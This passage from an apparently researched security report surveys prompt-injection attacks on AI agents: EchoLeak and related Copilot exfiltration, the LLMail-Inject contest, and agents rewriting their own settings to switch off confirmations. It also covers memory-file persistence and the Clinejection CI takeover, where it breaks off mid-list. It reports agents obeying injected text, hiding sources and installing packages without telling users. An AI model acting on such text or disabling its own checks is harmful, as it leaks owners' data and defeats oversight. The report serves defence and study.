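WebMCP, an experimental browser feature, lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser, which may be working inside the user's logged-in session. Google Chrome's (2026) guidance for developers of such agents distinguishes malicious manifests from contaminated outputs. In a malicious manifest, the website itself hides instructions in its tool definitions. Contaminated outputs come from an otherwise trustworthy site that returns someone else's hostile text, such as a user comment. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), written for Microsoft, had already made much the same distinction and equated the attack on tool definitions with MCP's tool poisoning. The postmark-mcp package fits neither category because its attack involved no hostile text.

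A trustworthy site can help by warning the agent about its own outputs. A companion guide from Google Chrome (2026) gives tool authors a label for results that contain untrusted content, as well as labels for tools that only read data and for tools with serious consequences, such as transferring money. Chrome advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise, but a malicious site writes its own labels and can mark a harmful tool as read-only.

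Some of Chrome's other recommendations don't rely on the site's honesty. An agent can restrict itself to websites relevant to the user's task, or use a "critic", a separate language model that compares the proposed call with the user's request, typically without being given the untrusted content. In the WhatsApp attack, a critic would have compared a request to greet a friend with a call that sent pages of chat history to an unknown number. Chrome classes critics as probabilistic, so they catch some attacks and miss others.

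### Pinning, review and signing

Software developers already have ways to check components that strangers wrote. Pinning fixes a component to one version, or a description to one exact text, and rejects anything else until the owner approves it. In a review, a person or a scanner examines the component before anyone uses it. Signing adds a cryptographic mark to a file that shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since.

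| Attack | Pinning | Review | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description changes after approval | Stops it | Works only if repeated at every change | Fails if the publisher signs the new text |
| Description malicious from the start | Preserves the malicious text | Can catch it | Identifies the publisher at most |
| Malicious code in an installed package | Helps if the pinned version is clean | Can catch it | Can expose an impersonator |
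| Malicious code on the publisher's own machine | Can't fix what runs there | Can't see what runs there | Can't prove what runs there |
| Hostile text in a trustworthy server's results | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack. Trail of Bits recommends a form of it called trust on first use, in which the client raises an alert when a server adds a tool or changes a description. Within days of the demonstration, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for both poisoned and changed descriptions. Pinning works only if the client enforces it. The security company AIR claims in *Plugin4Shell* that an attacker could replace a trusted plugin in four leading coding agents despite pinning.

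A pinned component also keeps its old flaws, so an owner who pins everything must keep reviewing updates or stay exposed to attacks that newer versions prevent. Some flaws are never fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports one in Anthropic's early reference server for controlling a browser through Puppeteer, which lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine. The maintainers archived that server in May 2025 and will not fix the flaw.

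Review is weaker in practice than the table suggests because often nobody does it. Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that OX got a harmless test server into 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces. OX has a separate dispute with Anthropic over how MCP starts local servers. In a later survey covered by The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers. Some of these servers had expired domains, which a stranger could register and use to answer in the original server's place.

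The agent may choose the server instead of the owner. Glow Labs studied sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested an outdated MCP server, and in 98 percent of them the agent appeared to have supplied the package's name from its training data. Help Net Security reports that in one session the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. A company can require staff to use an approved list of servers, but the harness has to enforce that list on the agent as well.

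Scanners can review more servers than people can, but they work less well when an attacker splits the malicious behaviour across several parts of a server, each of which looks harmless alone. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 114 malicious servers to study this kind of attack. They report that existing defences are less effective against it and against previously unseen attacks.

A signature only shows who published a server. If Postmark had signed its server and clients had required that signature, they would have rejected the impostor. But anyone can sign their own work, and the publisher of the fact-of-the-day server could have signed both of its descriptions. Signatures are also much less useful when a server runs on its publisher's machines, as 67 percent did in OX's study, because a customer can't confirm that the signed code is the code in use. OX could identify a source owner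 for only 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages, so many servers have no known publisher whose signature a client could require.

Owners can also limit what a bad server can reach by disabling servers that aren't in use, as Trail of Bits advises. If the fact-of-the-day server had run only in sessions without WhatsApp, there would have been no sending tool for its new description to redirect. This remedy would not have helped owners who used postmark-mcp, because the malicious code was in the mail tool itself.

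## Email assistants, EchoLeak and the LLMail-Inject contest

An attacker can reach an email assistant just by sending it an email, whereas the developer of postmark-mcp had to persuade people to install a package.

Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can put text in its owner's inbox. The same mailbox holds contracts, password resets and personal letters, so an assistant that searches it already has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, exposure to untrusted content and access to private data. Any email the assistant sends goes out under the owner's name and cannot be recalled.

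### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's mail, files and chats, by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything and only has to keep using Copilot.

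The attacker first had to get Copilot to read the email. Copilot searches the organisation's content for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Systems like this often turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the passages closest to the question. An email about one subject would therefore come up only for questions about that subject. The researchers wrote one long email, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks, and presented each part as a guide to a different everyday topic, such as staff onboarding or leave. Every part contained the same instructions, so an employee's question about leave could bring them into the prompt. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked and gives no retrieval rate, but reports that the method succeeded for various topics.

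The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. A server records the addresses that browsers request from it, so the request itself delivers the data. Microsoft had safeguards against most of these steps:

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
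| Copilot retrieves it during an unrelated question | Nothing kept outsiders' mail apart from internal content | The model processed both together |
| Copilot puts private data in a link | A filter that removes external links from answers | The filter missed a variant format that lists the address separately from the link's text |
| Copilot writes an image address instead, which needs no click | The same filter | It had the same gap for images |
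| The browser fetches the image | A list of domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it |
| Copilot names its sources | References that could have exposed the email | The email told its "recipient" never to mention it, and Copilot complied |

The researchers first tried a SharePoint service for the fifth stage, but using it required the victim to accept an invitation. The Teams service had no such requirement.

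Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips the variant links and embedded images from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options that restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. Removing links blocks one route for sending data out, while excluding outside mail keeps the attacker's text away from the model but also prevents Copilot from answering questions about what a client wrote.

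Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures actual damage. The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's context: the conversation, retrieved material and some preloaded details. That could still be very sensitive if an employee had just asked about a planned merger.

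EchoLeak was less new than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call attacks of this kind largely theoretical before it. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) recounts a Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. The victim had to click that link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click and made Copilot likely to retrieve the malicious email even when the user asked about something unrelated.

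### Leaks without a send tool

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The employee's browser sent the data out in a web request. Checking Copilot's permissions for a way to send email would not have revealed this channel, and removing a send tool from a similar assistant would not close it.

In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and visited a URL containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

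A later variant, ZombieAgent, gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made URLs, one for each letter and digit. The agent could leak data one character at a time by visiting the matching URLs in order, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes. A rule against URLs that the agent composes itself would not stop this, because the attacker supplies every URL in full. Meta's stricter rule for its travel assistant would stop it, because it allows only URLs from trusted sources.

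Closing individual channels has not been enough for Copilot either. In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, which had joined Cato Networks when that company bought Aim, published three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin with a hostile email that Copilot processes during a normal request, but the data leaves by different routes, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains:

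- **Images:** Copilot put private data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
- **Generated files:** Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background services later visited it.
- **Code:** Copilot ran a program that sent the data out from its sandbox.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic, and that Copilot would not carry out direct instructions from the email but could follow ones that looked like legitimate requests. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in its complaint that Microsoft has made "too little progress".

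Attacks have repeatedly used Microsoft's own services as relays. Teams forwarded the request in EchoLeak, and Bing did so in both ReLeak and SearchLeak, a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how SearchLeak used Bing, which was already on the approved image list that Ravia printed in 2025. A list of trusted domains offers little protection if a service at one of them will fetch any address it receives. Document creation and code execution have since opened more routes for data to leave Copilot, though neither looks like a way to send a message.

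### The LLMail-Inject contest

Aim's researchers showed that a prompt injection attack could succeed with one carefully prepared email. Microsoft and several partners ran a public contest between December 2024 and April 2025 to collect evidence on how often such attempts fail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct emails.

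Each entrant wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read mail and call a tool for sending it. The entrant had to make the assistant send a specified text to a specified address. There were four scenarios:

1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of them hostile.
2. The user asks for a summary of ten emails, with the hostile one in the middle.
3. The user asks about a project, and the assistant searches for the ten most relevant emails, so the hostile one has to rank among them.
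4. The search works the same way, but the entrant also has to steal a profit forecast from another email.

The organisers combined these scenarios with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defences. Spotlighting marked the emails as untrusted. Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a text classifier, looked for injected instructions. TaskTracker examined the model's internal state for signs of drift from the user's task. Another language model, used as a "judge", checked whether the email contained an attack. The fifth defence combined the other four.

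In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, fewer than 1 percent of about 371,000 submissions succeeded. The assistant retrieved about 180,000 emails that the defences did not flag, but only 7,200 of these led it to call the send tool, and 3,000 produced the right recipient and content. Of the 183,000 flagged emails, 34,000 triggered the tool and 21,400 would have succeeded if they had not been flagged. Detection therefore stopped about 88 percent of otherwise successful attacks.

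The tool-call rate was 4 percent for unflagged emails and 19 percent for flagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and controlling the model. Some of the gap may simply be due to harmless emails that entrants sometimes submitted to see how the defences reacted. Some evasive attacks still worked, including an email from a supposed friend who was in trouble with the boss and offered pizza and beer in return for help.

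The contest's organisers also calculated the share of teams that eventually solved each challenge they attempted, which better reflects an attacker who keeps trying. The table shows this share for the data-theft scenario with GPT-4o-mini, alongside false alarms on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a former US energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
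|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not applicable, as it flags nothing |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on the version |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | 10.0% |

Across all scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. The numbers varied widely, and a program could easily produce 506 emails. One team in six still got past the combined defence, which also flagged one harmless email in ten. Someone who receives 80 emails a day would have about eight wrongly flagged, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for a deployed product without further adjustment.

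Entrants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which stages their email had passed. A real attacker would rarely get this feedback, so these team success rates may be higher than attackers would achieve against an ordinary mailbox. In the second phase, with stronger defences, no submission defeated the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed the classifier and the judge's instructions and added a blocklist of earlier attacks, among other changes, so it is unclear which change helped most.

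Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks on other models without adapting them. GPT-4o made the unauthorised call in 58 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47 percent and GPT-5 with high reasoning in 22.8 percent. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful techniques, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released newer models, which these tests do not cover. The researchers also did not refine attacks that failed, so success rates could be higher even on the models they tested.

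### What each email power adds

The assistant in the LLMail-Inject contest could send email to any address. A real product can offer much narrower permissions, so "access to email" is too vague a term for deciding which permissions an agent should have.

| Power | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|
| Read | Private mail enters the context and can leak through links, images or other tools |
| Draft | The owner may send the attacker's text after a quick glance |
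| Reply in a thread | The agent can send private data straight back to the attacker who wrote the email |
| Send to known contacts | The attacker can deceive people who trust the owner, or pass the injection to their assistants |
| Send to anyone | The agent can deliver private data to any address the attacker chooses |
| Change forwarding rules | The attacker can receive future mail without needing the agent again |
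| Delete | The attacker can destroy records or remove warnings that might expose the attack |

An email assistant that can only reply within a thread can still send stolen data to an attacker, because the attacker is already in the thread. Limiting it to known contacts gives better protection against strangers, but not against someone who has taken over a colleague's account. If the software counts everyone who has written to the owner as a known contact, an attacker can become one by sending a single email.

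Forwarding rules deserve particular caution because the mail service keeps applying them after the agent's session has ended. Replacing the model or disconnecting the agent does not stop a malicious rule from leaking mail. If the forwarded mail includes password-reset links, the attacker may gain access to other accounts. Most owners rarely change these rules, so they lose little if the agent cannot change them.

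Deleting data reveals nothing to the attacker, but it can do lasting damage. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reworded contest attacks to delete calendar events, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 45 percent of cases. If an assistant can move messages to a recoverable folder but can't empty that folder, the owner keeps most of the convenience and has a chance to undo the harm.

### Draft-only modes and recipient allowlists

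In a draft-only mode, the agent writes messages and the owner sends them. This prevents the agent from sending private data to a stranger and gives the owner a chance to notice a wrong recipient or an odd request. It does not stop a leak such as EchoLeak's, which did not require the agent to send a message. An owner can also miss data hidden in a draft with invisible characters, which the 2024 Copilot attack used. Mail software can strip those characters and show the full address of every link before the owner approves the draft.

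Reviewing drafts also takes time. If checking and sending each one takes 20 seconds, 90 replies a day take half an hour, and the owner can't leave the assistant to answer mail overnight. Still, Claw Times reports that Salesforce made human confirmation the default for its agents' email actions in 2026, after the security company Capsule disclosed an injection flaw.

A recipient allowlist lets the agent send email without review, but only to approved addresses. The harness or the mail service checks each recipient against the list, so a persuasive email can't bypass the check. The check is better done by the mail service, because a malicious tool like postmark-mcp could add a recipient after the harness had approved the call. An allowlist works well for an agent that sends daily reports to five colleagues, but badly for sales or customer support, where much of the useful mail goes to new contacts.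 Approving a company's whole domain makes the list easier to maintain, but lets a hostile message reach everyone there.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved recipients can fail even when the user is the only person on the list. In May 2026, Willison (2026) highlighted a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. An injected instruction could make the agent include an external image in the message, with private data in the image's address. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image and passed the data to the attacker. The data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, which would let the attacker download the files.

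The allowlist limited who received the message, but the message could still contact an outside server. The data would not have leaked this way if the agent had been restricted to plain text and the mail program did not load images or preview links automatically. The owner would lose formatted reports and embedded charts, a minor loss for an agent that sends mail unattended. Drafts need the same restriction, because an external image could load when the owner opens a draft to check it.

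## File access and agents that rewrite their own configuration

Coding agents work in a project folder, where they edit source code and create new files. Writing a file seems much less dangerous than running a command, and some harnesses have let agents write files freely while asking the user to approve commands. That division makes sense only if nothing acts on the file afterwards. In a software project, many programs do:

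| File | What acts on it | What an attacker could gain by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Editor settings | The code editor and any agent built into it | Turn off confirmations, or make the editor start a different program |
| MCP configuration | The host | Start any program under the name of an MCP server |
| Git configuration | Git, which records the history of a project's files | Run a command when Git processes certain files |
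| Build and test scripts | The tools that build and test the software | Run commands at the next build or test |
| Instruction and memory files | The agent | Influence later sessions |
| Shell startup file | The user's command line | Run commands each time the user opens a terminal |

Most of these programs run with the user's own permissions and don't check who wrote the file. An injected instruction can therefore get a command onto the machine through a file-writing tool, even if the agent has no shell or the harness asks before every shell command.

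### How Copilot switched off its own confirmations

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the open project and save them straight to disk without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how an attacker could use this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-53773, to run commands on a developer's computer.

In the demonstration, the hostile text was in a source code file that the developer asked Copilot about. A web page, a GitHub issue or an MCP tool result could have carried it too. The text led the agent to edit the project's settings file, creating it if necessary, and add a setting that turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental but already included in the standard version of the editor. Copilot applied it immediately, and the agent's next call ran a terminal command without asking for confirmation.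 The first demonstration opened the calculator, and a later one downloaded malware that put the machine under remote control.

The harness did enforce a rule that commands need approval, but the agent could edit the file that switched the rule off.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November post in which the researcher Ari Marzouk announced that he had bypassed that fix and that Microsoft had issued another under CVE-2025-64660. According to The Hacker News (2025), the later flaw involves editing a different file, the workspace configuration, which can override the settings of the projects it contains.

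Marzouk had spent six months looking for such flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that he found more than thirty, and that every AI code editor and coding assistant he tested was vulnerable. Some of his attacks changed an editor setting that names a program to run, so the editor ran the attacker's program instead. The Hacker News notes that the attacks through settings and workspace files work only if the agent's file writes are approved automatically. Requiring approval for each write would therefore block them, provided the harness waits for approval before saving the file.

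### A Slack message that started a program in Cursor

Cursor, another AI code editor, did not always wait for the user's approval. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw named by Aim Labs, the team behind EchoLeak. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, and Cursor fetches it through a Slack MCP server. The message gets the agent to "improve" Cursor's MCP configuration by adding a server.

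The configuration for a server that runs on the user's machine contains the command that starts it, so adding an entry means choosing a program to run. Cursor ran the command in each new entry as soon as the entry appeared in the file, without confirmation. It showed the edit to the user as a suggestion but had already saved it, so the command had run before the user could reject the edit.

The official record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the gap differently. Cursor required approval to edit an existing configuration file of this kind but not to create a new one, so the attack worked only if the workspace didn't already have the file. Abu's account concerns a file in the user's home directory and doesn't mention this condition. In both accounts, Cursor's approval step failed to stop the write that the attack depended on.

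Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. According to The Hacker News, users received the patch in version 1.3 on 29 July, though the official record lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version. Tenable says that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure, but its only evidence is that the researchers had reported it privately.

### Missing checks in Anthropic's Git server

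Anthropic's reference Git server lets an agent read a project's history and record changes to it. The owner can start the server with an option that names one repository, which appears to limit the agent to that repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three flaws that an attacker could exploit through a README file, an issue description or a web page that the model reads.

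The server never checked whether the repository in a tool call was the one the owner had named (CVE-2025-68145), so an agent could work on any repository on the machine. Another tool could turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Together, these flaws let an attacker use injected text to turn the folder holding a user's login keys into a repository and bring the keys into the model's context. The attacker would still have needed a way to retrieve the keys from there.

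The third flaw (CVE-2025-68144) was in the tools that compare versions of files and switch between them. They passed their arguments straight to Git, which treats some arguments as options, including one that writes the result of a comparison to a file. An attacker could use that option through injected text to overwrite any file the server had permission to change, usually leaving it empty. Cyata also found a way to delete a file by moving it into one branch of a new repository and then switching to another branch.

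To run code, an attacker also needed a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the file-writing feature built into most AI editors. Cyata first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but Git ignores a hook that lacks execute permission, and the available tools couldn't set that permission. Cyata used filters instead, which don't need it. Filters are commands named in Git's configuration that transform files as they enter or leave the repository's records. The filesystem server wrote the configuration, and the Git server then staged a file, which made Git run the attacker's command.

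Anthropic marked Cyata's first report as merely informative on 25 June 2025. Cyata then added the findings on overwriting and code execution, and Anthropic accepted the report on 10 September. The fixes came in stages:

- Anthropic removed the tool that creates repositories in version 2025.9.25, as MITRE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records.
- The server now rejects arguments that look like options and checks that the rest name something real in the repository's history, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).
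- It also checks that each requested path lies within the permitted repository.

The last two fixes arrived in December, and The Hacker News (2026) gives 2025.12.18 as the version that contains them.

### Safe servers in unsafe combinations

Someone reviewing the filesystem server alone would have seen a tool that writes text to files and can't run anything. The Git server could run Git but couldn't write the configuration that made Git dangerous. Cyata still advises owners to check which servers run together, even after the fixes. This is sound advice because a filesystem server that can write inside an existing repository's Git folder could in principle plant the same kind of filter there, even if the Git server had no flaws.

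Two servers used together can also leak data even if neither has a bug. Schulz, Martin and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in April 2025 in *MCP*, using Claude Desktop with one server that fetches web pages and another that reads and writes files. The user asked for help with a tax document and approved both tools so that the agent could download it to the right folder. Hidden instructions in the document then made the agent read other files and send their contents out in a web address. Claude Desktop asked for approval only the first time the agent used each tool in a chat, so no new dialog appeared.

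Schulz and colleagues judged that 16 of the 20 reference servers then available could bring an injection into the client. Checking servers one at a time is therefore not enough, but checking combinations is a lot of work. Ten servers make 45 pairs, and an editor's built-in tools add more.

The Git flaws involve unchecked paths and arguments, which programmers have dealt with for decades. In a program that only its owner runs, such a bug adds little risk, since the owner could overwrite the same file directly. But when a model chooses the arguments, anyone whose text the model reads can influence them. A developer who writes an MCP server for local use should therefore check its inputs as carefully as those of a public website.

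### Instructions that return in the next session

Coding agents load certain files at the start of every session, including instruction files with a project's conventions and memory files with facts the agent has saved. Claude Code reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and several agents read AGENTS.md. If an injection is saved in one of these files, the agent loads it again in later sessions.

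*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) studies this as "context privilege escalation". Text can gain trust when it moves from a tool result, which models learn to treat with low priority, into a place with higher priority. It can also gain scope when it moves from one session to every session in a project, or to all of a user's projects. The gain in trust depends on the harness. Codex and Claude Code present a project's instruction file to the model as the user's words, but Cline, OpenClaw and four others present it at system level, with the developer's rules.

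The researchers tested 12 harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Their analysis program searched each harness's code for sources of context, meaning anything the harness adds to the prompt. It then put a random marker in each source and looked for it in the requests sent to the model. This confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 entered the prompt at system level. Many were obscure, such as file names, recent commit messages and fields in configuration files.

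Pairing each source with others that had more trust or wider scope gave 1,761 possible routes. The program tested each route in two runs. In the first, it placed an instruction in the less privileged source and checked whether the agent copied it to the more privileged one. For the second, it deleted the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated request to see whether the agent loaded the copy and followed it. The instructions were harmless, such as telling the agent to add a certain phrase to its answer. The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six of the harnesses and for all 12 together.

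| Harness | Routes tested | Instruction reached the more privileged source | Agent then followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 103 | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Code | 51 | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini CLI | 102 | 100% | 64% |
| Codex | 127 | 72% | 63% |
| OpenClaw | 468 | 48% | 47% |
| Aider | 62 | 68% | 39% |
| All 12 | 1,761 | 75% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, followed the instruction on almost the same number of routes, 1,028 compared with 1,034. Claude Code did so on 61 percent of its routes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 78 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

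These percentages apply only when the attacker already controls the less privileged source, so they don't measure the chance that a hostile web page will take over an agent. Only 30 of the 282 sources were tool results, and a stranger can write a web page much more easily than a line in someone's configuration. However, the program used one simple template for its instructions, and Li and colleagues expect that an expert could make more routes work.

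They also built complete attacks by hand. In one, a project maintainer gives Cline permission only to read and edit files, then asks it to look at a GitHub issue. The maintainer warns Cline about prompt injection and tells it to print any hostile instructions instead of following them. The model recognises the attack and prints the instructions. But Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's output, and the printed text contains those tags, so it carries out the attacker's call. The call writes an instruction file and changes Cline's configuration to approve commands automatically.

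In another attack, a user checks the obvious instruction files in an unfamiliar repository, then runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox to explore it. Gemini CLI also searches subfolders and finds a hostile instruction file several levels down. That file leads the agent to call its tool for saving memories, which writes to the user's personal memory file outside the sandbox. Deleting the repository does not remove the memory, and Gemini CLI loads it in every other project the user opens.

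One agent can also change another's settings, a risk that Embrace The Red had raised in 2025. Li and colleagues hid instructions in a commit message, which Claude Code loads when it starts. Claude Code then added what looked like a formatting comment to a source file. Aider, which was running in the background and watching for comments addressed to it, treated the comment as a request to loosen Claude Code's permissions. Preventing each agent from editing its own settings would not have stopped this attack.

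OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline address some of them. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a list of everything their harness loads into the prompt, with its role and scope. With such a list, the Gemini CLI user would have known to check the subfolders, though few people would check every file on it.

### Protecting the files that control the agent

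The December fix to the Git server used path canonicalisation. A path may not lead where it appears to, because it can contain steps up to a parent folder or pass through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. According to GitLab's advisory, the server now follows any links to find the real locations of the permitted _repository_ and the requested path, then checks that the path is inside the repository. Any tool that limits an agent to one folder needs this kind of check. It would not have protected Copilot, because the settings file was inside the project, where the agent had permission to write.

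Harnesses can also protect some paths. In Claude Code, these include the folders that hold Git's data, the editor's settings and Claude Code's own configuration. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to protected paths, except in a mode that bypasses permissions and in some planning sessions. The program enforces these rules itself, so an instruction file can influence what the model attempts but can't change what Claude Code allows.

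Approval prompts for configuration changes matter most to people who have turned off other approvals. In Li and colleagues' study, 10 of the 12 harnesses could edit their own configuration in automatic mode, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's bypass mode now skips those prompts too, and Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments such as containers. Someone who uses it on an ordinary laptop has less protection than the study reported for Claude Code.

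NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) goes further and recommends blocking all agent writes to configuration files, wherever they are, with no option for the user to approve one. Users would have to change the files by hand. This prevents a hurried user from approving a bad edit, but it also prevents the agent from installing an MCP server on request or updating its own instruction file. That seems a minor inconvenience for permissions, hooks and MCP servers, which most people rarely change. It is a bigger problem for memory files, because an agent that can't write to them can't remember anything between sessions.

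NVIDIA argues that the operating system should enforce the block, because a harness can check the tool calls it receives but not what a program does after it starts. An agent that couldn't edit a settings file directly could write a short script to do it. The block also has to cover the harness's own tools, because in the Gemini CLI attack the memory tool wrote to a file outside the sandbox.

Blocking the agent's writes doesn't protect against hostile configuration that arrives with a project. Li and colleagues gave Codex a pull request that contained a backdoor and a new instruction file. The file took priority over the project's own instructions and contained an instruction to ignore the folder with the backdoor. Codex approved the change, but it found the backdoor when the researchers submitted the same code without the file. A reviewing agent should therefore take its instructions from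 the version of the project that the maintainers have already accepted.

Build and test scripts are harder to protect, because editing them is part of a coding agent's job. A capability that covers only the source folder would keep the agent away from the editor's settings, but the developer will also run the code in that folder. If injected text leads the agent to add a harmful line to a test, the line runs the next time anyone tests the project, possibly on a colleague's machine. A developer who reviews the agent's work before running it has to read the tests and build scripts as carefully as the feature they asked for.

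## Shell access and the Cline compromise

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, one of the coding agents in Li and colleagues' study, gave shell access to an agent that read messages from strangers. About eight weeks later, someone used one of the developers' publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

### An issue title that installed a package

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to the project's GitHub repository to sort new issues and give a first reply. The agent was Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.5. It ran inside a CI workflow, an automated job that builds, tests or manages a software project and often holds access tokens. GitHub runs each such job on a temporary computer. Cline's settings let anyone with a GitHub account start the workflow by filing an issue, and the agent could read and write files, fetch web pages and run shell commands.

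The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that a stranger could take over the job through an issue's title, which the workflow pasted into the prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's own repository, but it could lead to an attacker's code. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub lets people reach changes made in a personal copy of a repository through the original repository's address.

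A package can run a script while it installs, so the model saw only an ordinary installation command and had no chance to inspect the script. Khan reports that the agent installed the package in every test, though he doesn't say how many tests he ran. He tested on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key for Anthropic's models. In a later update, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he did not test on Cline's own repository.

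### From the triage job to the publishing tokens

At first sight, an attacker would have gained little. The job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change Cline's code, according to Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident. The only secret directly within reach was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. To do more, the attacker needed lateral movement, the step from one compromised system to a more valuable one. Three other parts of Cline's set-up made that possible:

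- **The build cache** stores components that a job has downloaded or prepared, so that later jobs can reuse them.
- **The nightly release job** built a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC and published it for people who wanted to try new features early.
- **The publishing tokens** let that job upload new versions to three online stores. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX distribute Cline's extension for code editors, and npm distributes its command-line version.

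GitHub let every job on the repository's main branch read and write the same cache, even if the job's authors had never set it up to use caching. The triage job could not overwrite or delete existing entries. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, and since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately, where it used to wait up to a day. From the shell, an attacker could therefore proceed in four steps:

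1. Fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries.
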